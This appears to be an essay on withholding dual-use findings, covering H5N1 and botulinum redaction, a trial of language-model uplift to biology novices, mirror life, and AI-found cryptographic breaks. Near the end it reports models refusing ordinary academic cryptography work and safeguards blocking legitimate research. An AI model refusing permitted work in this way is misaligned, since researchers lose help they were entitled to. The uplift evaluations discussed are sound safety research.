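The six dissenters thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper looked as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could be misused at once. They also doubted that defenders could do much with the details. In their view, surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and the changes that arose in the laboratory might not be the ones that arise in nature, so looking for them could distract from more important changes.

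The papers did not contain the data needed to settle the first of these disagreements. The WHO report noted that neither study had been designed to measure how severe a disease the altered viruses caused or how easily they spread. The board had to decide how much to withhold without those measurements.

Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote afterwards that the meeting's agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration" and that the board had only postponed the problem, according to CTV News. David Relman, who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, called Osterholm's concerns legitimate.

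The journals published both papers in full in May and June 2012, as CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports. The board had changed its estimate of the danger and had also lost its preferred option, so its reversal does not prove, as some people think, that its first recommendation was wrong. Its members had supported redaction on the assumption that health laboratories would still get the details. Without a way to arrange that, they had to choose between giving the details to everyone and giving them to hardly anyone. In March they were still urging the government to build a system for controlled access. Researchers have since arranged tiered access for some data on AI-designed toxins, but in 2012 there was no such system to copy.

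### The botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, which bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that it had found an eighth type of the toxin, the first new one in more than 40 years. The bacteria that made it came from a baby with botulism. In the team's tests, none of the available antitoxins worked against the new toxin.

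Arnon asked to leave the genetic sequence out, and the journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database. The editors wanted other scientists to know about the toxin promptly. Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that they planned to add the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin. Fouchier, who had been through a similar argument, asked Branswell why the team could not wait for the antitoxin and then publish everything.

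NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) quotes a reviewer who had given the journal the same advice. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately but warned that without it the paper offered "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts", and suggested publishing in full after a year or two.

Casadevall and five colleagues praised the journal for its prudence. All six had been members of the NSABB when it recommended the same treatment for the bird flu papers. They also noted that the journal had not settled how other scientists would get the data to check the work and develop treatments, who would count as a responsible scientist, or when the secrecy would end.

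None of those questions had a good answer. Officials had been asking for the bacteria themselves since long before the papers appeared, so that they could test existing treatments:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks for the bacteria |
| May 2012 | Arnon meets officials from several federal agencies, who ask for them again |
| October 2013 | The papers appear without the sequence |
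| January 2014 | The CDC receives the bacteria |
| December 2014 | Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration publish the sequence; the CDC says the stockpiled antitoxin works |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their full results |

The CDC found that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types. The part that antibodies bind to was very similar to the same part of one of those types, so the antitoxin already in the national stockpile neutralised it. Robert Tauxe of the CDC told NPR that the toxin did not seem to pose a new threat (*Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, 2014).

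Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the first tests may have come out differently because the Californian team had used an older, possibly weaker antitoxin from the Department of Defense. She called this a guess. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014), who had studied the toxin for 30 years, had already questioned whether anyone had checked that the team's antitoxins worked properly. He also noticed that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected the mice in some of the published tests, which suggested to him that the toxin was a hybrid.

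### What the missing sequence cost

Johnson suspected from the published papers that the toxin was a hybrid, but he could not prove it. He told NPR that with the gene, his laboratory could have made the toxin, purified it and settled the question. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School also suspected a hybrid and repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence. He said even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world recognise patients poisoned by the toxin. According to Rummel, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.

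The team had withheld the sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work, yet the secrecy made it harder for anyone to check whether that was true. The team believed that protection (*D*) was years away, but the antitoxin was already in storage, so there may have been no exposure window for secrecy to shorten. The team could not have known this from its own tests, though other laboratories could have told it.

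They lacked the bacteria as well as the sequence. The CDC waited at least two years for the bacteria, and the sequence was public less than a year after it received them. If Arnon had handed them over soon after the meeting in May 2012, the same work would have been finished around the spring of 2013 at the same pace. That was several months before the papers came out, so the journal might have had nothing to withhold.

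Leonard Smith of the US Army's infectious disease institute told NPR that Arnon was very reluctant to release the bacteria. Once the papers came out, there was also confusion over who had decided what. The California department at first told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, and a commentary in the journal said that a government committee had approved the papers. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied both claims on behalf of the US health department, saying that officials had not seen the manuscripts or recommended withholding anything. The California department then admitted its mistake. The journal's editors had assumed that Arnon would share the bacteria and the data with reputable scientists, but nobody had made that a condition of publication.

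Keeping the sequence secret was also awkward for the department. Arnon worried that anyone could request it under California's public records law, and that hackers might steal it. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive details and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

The department said that it rarely dealt with such discoveries and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the sequence from the public, but a weak one for withholding both the sequence and the bacteria from the CDC. Keim similarly thought in 2015 that the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence, but that the team should have shared the bacteria earlier and the sequence confidentially, under the agreements laboratories already use for exchanging materials. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence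 again from the bacteria. He suggested that in future an independent third party could hold such data, or that the secrecy could end on a fixed date.

A biologist in Arnon's position should therefore have the reason for secrecy tested before publishing. If a paper will withhold a sequence because no treatment works, another laboratory should confirm that first. The test needs only one or two trusted laboratories, so it is far easier to arrange than the worldwide system the bird flu papers would have required.

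### Whether written instructions are the barrier

Cutting a method from a paper protects people only if the method is what an attacker lacks. Scholars of biological weapons have long argued that attackers more often lack tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. For example, an experienced laboratory worker can often tell that an experiment is going wrong before any instrument shows it, but may struggle to explain how they know.

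In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel criticises American assessments of biological weapons for treating published science and equipment as most of what a weapon-maker needs. Vogel studied a team that built poliovirus in 2002 from its published genetic sequence, and found that the work depended on hands-on skill that the published paper could not convey. Many people had taken the result as proof that anyone could now do the same.

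Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly points out in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that well-funded state programmes with trained staff often took years to get results, even when they had the documents from earlier work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. She thinks secrecy was partly to blame for such failures, because people who hide their work from colleagues cannot easily learn from each other's mistakes.

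This history is a good reason to doubt that one published paper would turn an amateur into a threat, but it is less reassuring about skilled people. It also comes mostly from programmes that ended before 2000, and commercial kits and services now do some of the work that used to require hands-on experience.

Language models could weaken the barrier further if they can give novices the advice they would otherwise get from a colleague. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,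 with the models' safety filters off. All the volunteers received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but their only instruction for the laboratory work was a goal for each task.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Rate that the researchers had expected for the core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |

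The models made no significant difference to the main result, but volunteers who had them got further with most tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory work best by watching it.

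The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks, because few people in either group finished them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

### What the trial leaves open

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94% of the volunteers failed, even though both groups could read anything on the open internet, including a great deal of published biology. For people like them, the lack of one paper's method is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The trial did not test redaction, however, because it did not compare people who had a full paper with people who had a cut one.

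A trained biologist may already have the skills and lack only the particular result. This puts them in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of readers who could use a finding but not make it. The NSABB was worried about such readers in 2011, and the trial included none. In a 2026 piece for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors says that trials with teams of experts are essential but will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research itself could be dangerous.

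AI may also widen the group of capable readers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. It reports that the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology problems, while virologists working in their own specialities answered 22.1% correctly.

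The results for novices look different when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A model can apparently explain much that a beginner cannot then carry out by hand. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a more worrying conclusion that the UK's AI Security Institute drew from its own laboratory studies in 2025, which is that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This need not conflict with what Hong and colleagues found, because the two groups may have set different tasks or given different help.

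The models in the trial are now well over a year old. It started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. METR's author wants a new trial about every six months, but the first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A biologist deciding what to publish will therefore usually have to rely on evidence about older models than the ones attackers are using.

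The tacit-knowledge argument supports cutting less from a paper when the likely attackers are amateurs who lack a skill. It offers little support when they are trained and lack only a fact, such as a short list of genetic changes. Such facts are also the easiest to cut without affecting the rest of the paper.

### A warning before anyone could build it

The NSABB complained in 2012 that a finished manuscript was far too late a point to start managing a danger. By then the work exists, several people know the details, and the authors' careers depend on publishing. In December 2024, 38 scientists gave a warning much earlier. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages, describes a hazard that nobody can yet create.

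Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The group feared that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. It estimated that making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments, and it recommended that nobody try and that funders not fund attempts. Its members included some who had previously worked towards mirror life, as well as Relman, who had voted against full publication of Fouchier's paper.

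This warning carried what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since it drew attention to a possible weapon that few people had considered. The case for publishing was still much stronger than with bird flu. Readers could not use the warning for many years, whatever it contained, so *A* was very large. The best protection was for scientists and funders to decide not to build the thing, and they could not make that decision without knowing the reasons. A private warning would have missed many of them, including students choosing a research topic.

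The approach works only for hazards that people can foresee and that take a lot of expertise and money to create. Arnon's team could not have done the same, because the toxin it studied already existed in nature and was discovered through a sick child. It is also too early to say how well the mirror-life warning has worked. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium in the next ten years, that may be because of the warning or because building one is so difficult.

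### US policy on dual-use research

The United States has also tried to make the decision earlier. In March 2012, as the NSABB met to reconsider the bird flu papers, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous microbes and toxins. If an agency could not otherwise reduce a project's risks, it could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to redact their publications voluntarily. In October 2014 the government suspended funding for some experiments that might make a virus more dangerous, and from September 2015 it required universities and other institutions to review their own research.

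A broader policy was due to replace these rules on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It ended federal funding in countries such as China and Iran for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful in certain ways. It also required agencies to suspend such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the order's rules could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years.

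The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy that was about to take effect. The office had not issued a new policy when the deadline passed in September 2025, which left the suspension with no fixed end.

The order mainly covers which experiments the government will fund. Stopping a dangerous experiment avoids the question of how to publish it, but does nothing about discoveries like Arnon's, which come from treating patients. The order also didn't set up the controlled-access system that the NSABB asked for in 2012. A biologist who wants to withhold a sequence from the public but share it with the CDC would have to arrange that separately, preferably before the paper comes out.

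## Deciding how much of a cryptographic break to publish

Cryptographers reveal far more about their attacks than biologists do about dangerous microbes. Someone who breaks a cipher normally publishes the whole method, often with a program that demonstrates it, and a good attack can make a researcher's career.

### Why cryptographers publish attacks

Nobody knows how to prove outright that a practical cipher is secure. Its designers can show that every attack they know of would take too long, but they can't rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The best evidence that a cipher is secure is therefore that many skilled people have spent years publicly trying to break it and failed. If people who broke a cipher kept quiet, everyone else would still think it was secure.

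The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for civilian cryptography by inviting designers to submit schemes, publishing them and letting anyone attack them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that several entrants in an earlier NIST contest proved insecure, including SIKE, which was broken in an hour on a laptop. NIST dropped SIKE and continued with the remaining schemes.

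Publication is also less dangerous than in software because many attacks on ciphers are far from practical. Cryptographers often attack a weakened version of a cipher to see how much safety margin the full version has. AES-128, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, which nobody could arrange.

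Replacing a weak cryptographic algorithm takes years, so users need to hear about weaknesses long before anyone can exploit them. Researchers had been warning about SHA-1, a function that gives files a short fingerprint, for about twelve years before it was broken in practice in 2017. The team that broke it still held back their code for three months.

### Earlier attempts at secrecy

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, largely controlled American cryptography research until university researchers took up the subject in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a way to see papers before publication. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system, in which authors could send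 their papers to the NSA but did not have to follow its advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Some researchers took part for a while, but the system never became compulsory and gradually fell out of use.

In 1974, IBM designers working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, after talking to the NSA, told nobody else. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994 and explained that publishing it would have lost the United States its advantage over other countries.

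Users of the American standard were protected throughout. But designers elsewhere spent the 1980s building ciphers without knowing that they had to resist this attack, and Biham and Shamir found that some of those ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL, were vulnerable to it. The case is good evidence that a mathematical method can stay secret for a long time, though far fewer people were looking for such methods then.

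The third case concerns Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that lets a car recognise its key. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Barış Ege found weaknesses in it and told the chip's maker months before they planned to publish. Volkswagen, whose cars used the chip, asked them to leave out the algorithm. When they refused, Volkswagen went to court, and in June 2013 the High Court in London blocked the paper. It appeared in 2015, after long negotiations, with one sentence removed.

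Two years of secrecy did little for people who already owned the cars, because replacing the cipher would have required new keys and electronics. The secrecy also protected less than Volkswagen hoped, because the researchers had worked out the algorithm from software already available online.

### HAWK

The first important case of 2026 involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers built it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a NIST contest, where it survived two years of expert review. Like the disputes above, this case did not involve a practical break in cryptography that the whole internet relied on.

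On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Recovering a key for a small version of HAWK should have taken about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, but the new attack needed about 2<sup>38</sup>, or 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to be as secure as the designers intended, and small size was much of HAWK's appeal.

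Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. It then released a full paper and demonstration code, and a notice went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

Publishing the code for the HAWK attack was an easy decision because no product used HAWK, so no users were put at risk. It also let anyone confirm the result by running the code. Anthropic's attack on weakened AES can't be run, and two of the company's researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was right.

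In the same post, Anthropic raised the harder question of what researchers should do if a model broke something that people were actually using. It said that academia, government and industry would need to help answer it. According to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Axios later reported that the US government and the AI companies had been discussing the matter since the summer.

### The December disclosures

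On 30 November, before the harder case became public, Anthropic again published research openly, this time on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It had first consulted the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company said the results had no practical consequences for existing systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice schemes.

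Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The same day, in a joint statement on the NSA's website, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's lattice research.

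Both messages can be true, because a job that takes years may be urgent even if the danger is distant. But two organisations that each read only one message, and not the same one, would get very different ideas of how worried to be.

On the same day, eight large technology companies backed the call to migrate. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called for urgent action, but on its existing timetable.

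*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned different algorithms from the lattice work. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

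NIST (2026) published its own statement that evening. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST based this confidence on the research Anthropic had "reported", which seems to mean the published lattice papers. If so, the body responsible for civilian standards had not directly addressed the secret findings.

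Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings on 5 December, two days after the *Financial Times* reported them. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and their exact discovery timelines.

| | HAWK, July 2026 | The December findings |
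|---|---|---|
| What was weak | A candidate standard that nobody used | Cryptography in use on the internet |
| Who heard first | The designers, the US government and some companies | The US government, then Britain's NCSC and some companies |
| What the finders published | The full attack, with code | That weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical, and which standards are safe |
| What they withheld | Nothing essential | Algorithms, methods and exact timelines |
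| Who could check it | Anyone | Only people with access to the findings |
| Remedy | The designers withdrew the scheme | Migration over several years |

The December disclosure is at the first of the five levels and includes a few facts from the second. Google's researchers withheld their quantum circuits earlier in the year, but they at least named the scheme they could break.

A warning can affect markets even if it gives investors no way to judge how much danger they are in. The price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to establish ownership, fell sharply after the 2 December announcement, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected other reactions, including a CoinDesk report that the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's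 first year had each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address.

### Guessing from the guidance

Along with its warning, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, and suggested that larger versions of some established algorithms might do as a stopgap. Within a day, cryptographers were publishing guesses about which algorithms were weak and what kind of attack the companies had found, based on what the NSA had and had not flagged.

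Other clues came from people who had or might have had inside knowledge. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume that a broad range of older cryptography was affected. A well-known security writer passed on a claim from an unnamed source. By 7 December the *New York Times* had named an area of concern.

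The NSA may only have been enforcing its existing rules when it issued the guidance, but readers had no way to tell. As Matishak and Martin report, the agency did not say that anyone had broken the methods it flagged, and none of them is approved for US national security systems.

The guesses did damage whether or not they were right. Attackers learned the names from correct guesses as soon as defenders did, and defenders still lacked the official confirmation that would persuade a board to spend money. Wrong guesses may have led some organisations to start with the wrong systems.

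People who could have corrected mistakes mostly kept quiet. Soghoian's understanding is that the cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and that anyone who talks risks losing access to the most important event in the field in their careers. On 3 December, the day Whitehouse confirmed a valid discovery, experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though businesses should still migrate quickly.

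Protective advice can reveal a withheld finding, much as a software patch does. Writers should therefore test the advice together with the announcement, as they would a redacted draft. If the tester immediately names an algorithm, the writer can make the advice more general or name the algorithm officially. Leaving hints is worse than either option, because attackers can follow up every guess while defenders have the budget to act on only a few.

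### Reasons for withholding

Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' cryptographic skill to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time by finding weaknesses early. They endorsed the usual view that systems become trusted by surviving attempts to break them. They also quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not explain why they had withheld the names of the algorithms as well as the methods, except to say they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

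According to Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. Unlike HAWK, the affected cryptography is in use and will take years to replace, so defenders would get no quick benefit from seeing the attack. Attackers also have no patch they could compare with the old version to work out the methods. There is a similar case for withholding the names, which would tell every well-equipped group where to look. That clue is more useful now than when such work took specialists years, because a model can produce an attack like the one on HAWK in 60 hours.

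The secret may not last long. The two companies found their weaknesses separately and did not say whether they had found the same ones. If they had, somebody else could presumably find them too. The Reuters sources mention estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If a foreign laboratory with such models is already searching in the right place, secrecy might delay it by a few months. The NCSC's deadline for the most important British systems is the end of 2030.

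Whitehouse thought the discovery would remain "the domain of national security" and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. That is reassuring for bank customers, but it means that the likely attackers are the few who are highly skilled. Lewis and colleagues argued that, in biology, secrecy hinders such attackers least.

### Messages that attackers have already stored

Another reason for haste, according to the NSA, is that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. This changes how to calculate the exposure window for anything that has to stay secret.

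Suppose that attackers learn to break a cipher in year *A*, an organisation stops using it in year *D*, and its messages must stay secret for *S* years. If attackers have been recording all along, a message is at risk if it went out before *D* and will still be sensitive at *A*. The messages at risk are therefore those from year *A* − *S* to year *D*, a span of

*D* − *A* + *S* years,

or none if that number is negative. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca gave the same condition as a warning about quantum computers: an organisation has a problem whenever *S* + *D* is greater than *A*.

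A hypothetical hospital will finish migrating in year 4, two years before attackers are ready in year 6. By the earlier calculation, it has no exposure window. But if its patient records must stay secret for ten years, eight years of messages are exposed (4 − 6 + 10), those from the last four years and the next four.

Delaying attackers by a year protects a year of messages, and delaying the migration by a year exposes another year of messages, so the test for withholding a detail is the same as before. For signatures, the simpler *D* − *A* applies, because a forger usually has to act while people still accept the old scheme.

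### The critics, and the proposed restrictions

Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objects mainly to who controls the information. He complains that NIST named no algorithms and did not say whether the problem was a quantum one, which left the NSA, an agency many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful official source. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as its public voice. He also fears a panicked repeat of the Y2K upgrades, which prepared computers to handle dates from 2000 onward. Those upgrades had years of planning and testing, and this one would not. A rushed change can take down important systems, and he cites the recent failure at the US aviation authority as an example of what a network change can do.

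Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. They had always existed, and the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. There is no public evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. The suspicion still does harm, because the NSA advises on disclosure and also gains from being able to read other people's messages.

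The critics have some historical grounds for distrust. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device whose spare keys the US government would have held. The public learned of a serious flaw in it because Matt Blaze, an outside researcher, was free to look for one and publish what he found. The government eventually dropped the plan. Castro also cites the 2013 revelation that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew the standard.

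By then the argument had moved from publishing findings to making them at all. Citing two anonymous sources, Geo News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering three rules:

- people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work;
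- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If binding, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s. Authors could ignore the NSA under the 1981 system, but a researcher who depends on a company's model has to follow the company's rules.

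On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and suggested that the government might reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for its own institutions and national laboratories. The NSA said the same day that its work with AI companies was meant to protect them from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, thinks that broad restrictions could stifle independent research. Engineers need language models to find vulnerable systems and evaluate replacements, so limiting the models could delay the migration the government wants. In the longer run, he expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, small ones to go without, and young cryptographers to study abroad. His essay is openly polemical, and these are predictions, but colleagues had already told him that models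 were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier.

While he was writing, Anthropic announced that customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that this cryptography's security depends on. The safeguards apply even to security researchers the company has vetted. Anthropic concedes that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and parts of number theory, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models.

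That percentage is a poor measure of the effect on cryptographers, because they are a tiny share of users. If one session in 10,000 involved cryptographic research, blocking 0.006% of all sessions could stop 60% of that research. The company could give critics a more useful number by publishing the share of cryptography sessions that its safeguards interrupt.

Castro and Soghoian both think the restrictions would make Americans less safe. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Restricting research is also a much broader measure than withholding a finding. A researcher who withholds a method can still warn defenders that a scheme is unsafe, but no one can give that warning if no one was allowed to look for the weakness. The strongest argument for the restrictions is that thousands of customers, at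 least some of them hostile, could get the same attack from a model on general sale. That is a better argument for limiting what a public model will do for strangers than for stopping the work inside the laboratories.

### What organisations could do with the warning

| Decision | What officials and the companies had said by 8 December | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to migrate | Yes, and sooner than planned | Nothing |
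| What to move to | NIST's quantum-resistant standards | Nothing |
| Which systems to move first | High-risk and critical ones | Which algorithms are weak |
| How fast to go | Urgently, though there is no immediate threat | What an attack costs and who could carry one out |
| Whether a stopgap is safe | Larger versions of some algorithms may do for a while | NIST's revised view of the older standards |
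| Whether stored messages are at risk | Adversaries are collecting them | Which messages a weak algorithm protected |

The warning was most useful for the first two decisions, where mistakes do the most harm. An organisation could approve a budget, list the places where it uses older cryptography and ask its suppliers when they would support the new standards. Otto reports that the NSA also urged operators to build systems that let them swap algorithms easily, ahead of a deadline on 1 January. That advice is sensible whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

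Withholding the names did less harm here than withholding the model would have in the hotel lock example, because quantum computers already gave organisations a reason to replace their older public-key cryptography. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the plan that NIST completed in October deprecates the main older algorithms after 2030. A presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems.

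The names would still have helped organisations decide which systems to convert first. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, half using algorithm X and half algorithm Y, and can convert 250 a year. If it knows that X is weak, it can convert all the X systems within two years, and the average one stays exposed for one year. If it doesn't know, it converts both kinds at the same rate over four years, and the average X system stays exposed for two. Naming the algorithm therefore cuts the average exposure of X systems by a year without adding to the bank's work, so it's worth doing unless it would lead to attacks more than a year sooner. If nearly all the bank's systems use X, the name makes little difference to the order.

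Organisations also had no good way to decide how fast to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their migrations in the first half of 2027, whereas the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline after learning of the same discovery. The companies may have more engineers or face more determined spies, but a hospital can't tell from these dates how much disruption to accept to migrate sooner. Even a rough estimate of an attack's cost would have helped more than another call for urgency. No organisation can check whether an eavesdropper has already used the weakness, because decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

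Ordinary people had little to do. Whitehouse said that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates will cover most people who use reputable services and devices. The browser makers Google and Mozilla sped up their own changes after the warning. Machines that don't update automatically, such as hospital equipment and factory controls, are more difficult because their owners have to plan each replacement.

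Soghoian reports that NIST is reviewing whether its older standards are still adequate and will soon issue a faster timetable for retiring them. If NIST set earlier dates for some algorithms than for others, organisations would know what to replace first, but everyone else would also learn which algorithms NIST worries about most.

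## Proving a finding without showing it

Readers of a partial release can't repeat the work to check it, so they may have to spend money on the word of somebody who could be mistaken, exaggerating or selling something. Finders can offer three substitutes for the missing evidence:

| Substitute | What it can prove | What readers must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A particular document existed by a certain date | Everything the document says |
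| Review by trusted outsiders | The reviewers accepted what they saw | The reviewers' access, competence and independence |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The withheld object has the stated properties | The checking program, and any claim that goes beyond those properties |

### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. A hash commitment uses that code to fix a secret document, so that its author can't change it later without readers noticing. The locksmith with the hotel lock could make and open one in five steps:

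1. The locksmith writes the full report, adds a long random value and saves the file.
2. A standard hash function, such as SHA-3, turns the file into a code.
3. The locksmith publishes the code where other people will keep dated copies, and stores the file safely.
4. Once hotels have replaced the locks, the locksmith publishes the file, including the random value.
5. Readers run the same function on the file and compare the result with the earlier code.

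If the codes match, the file is the one the locksmith had at the start. Changing even one comma would produce a completely different code. The method works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to make two files with the same code.

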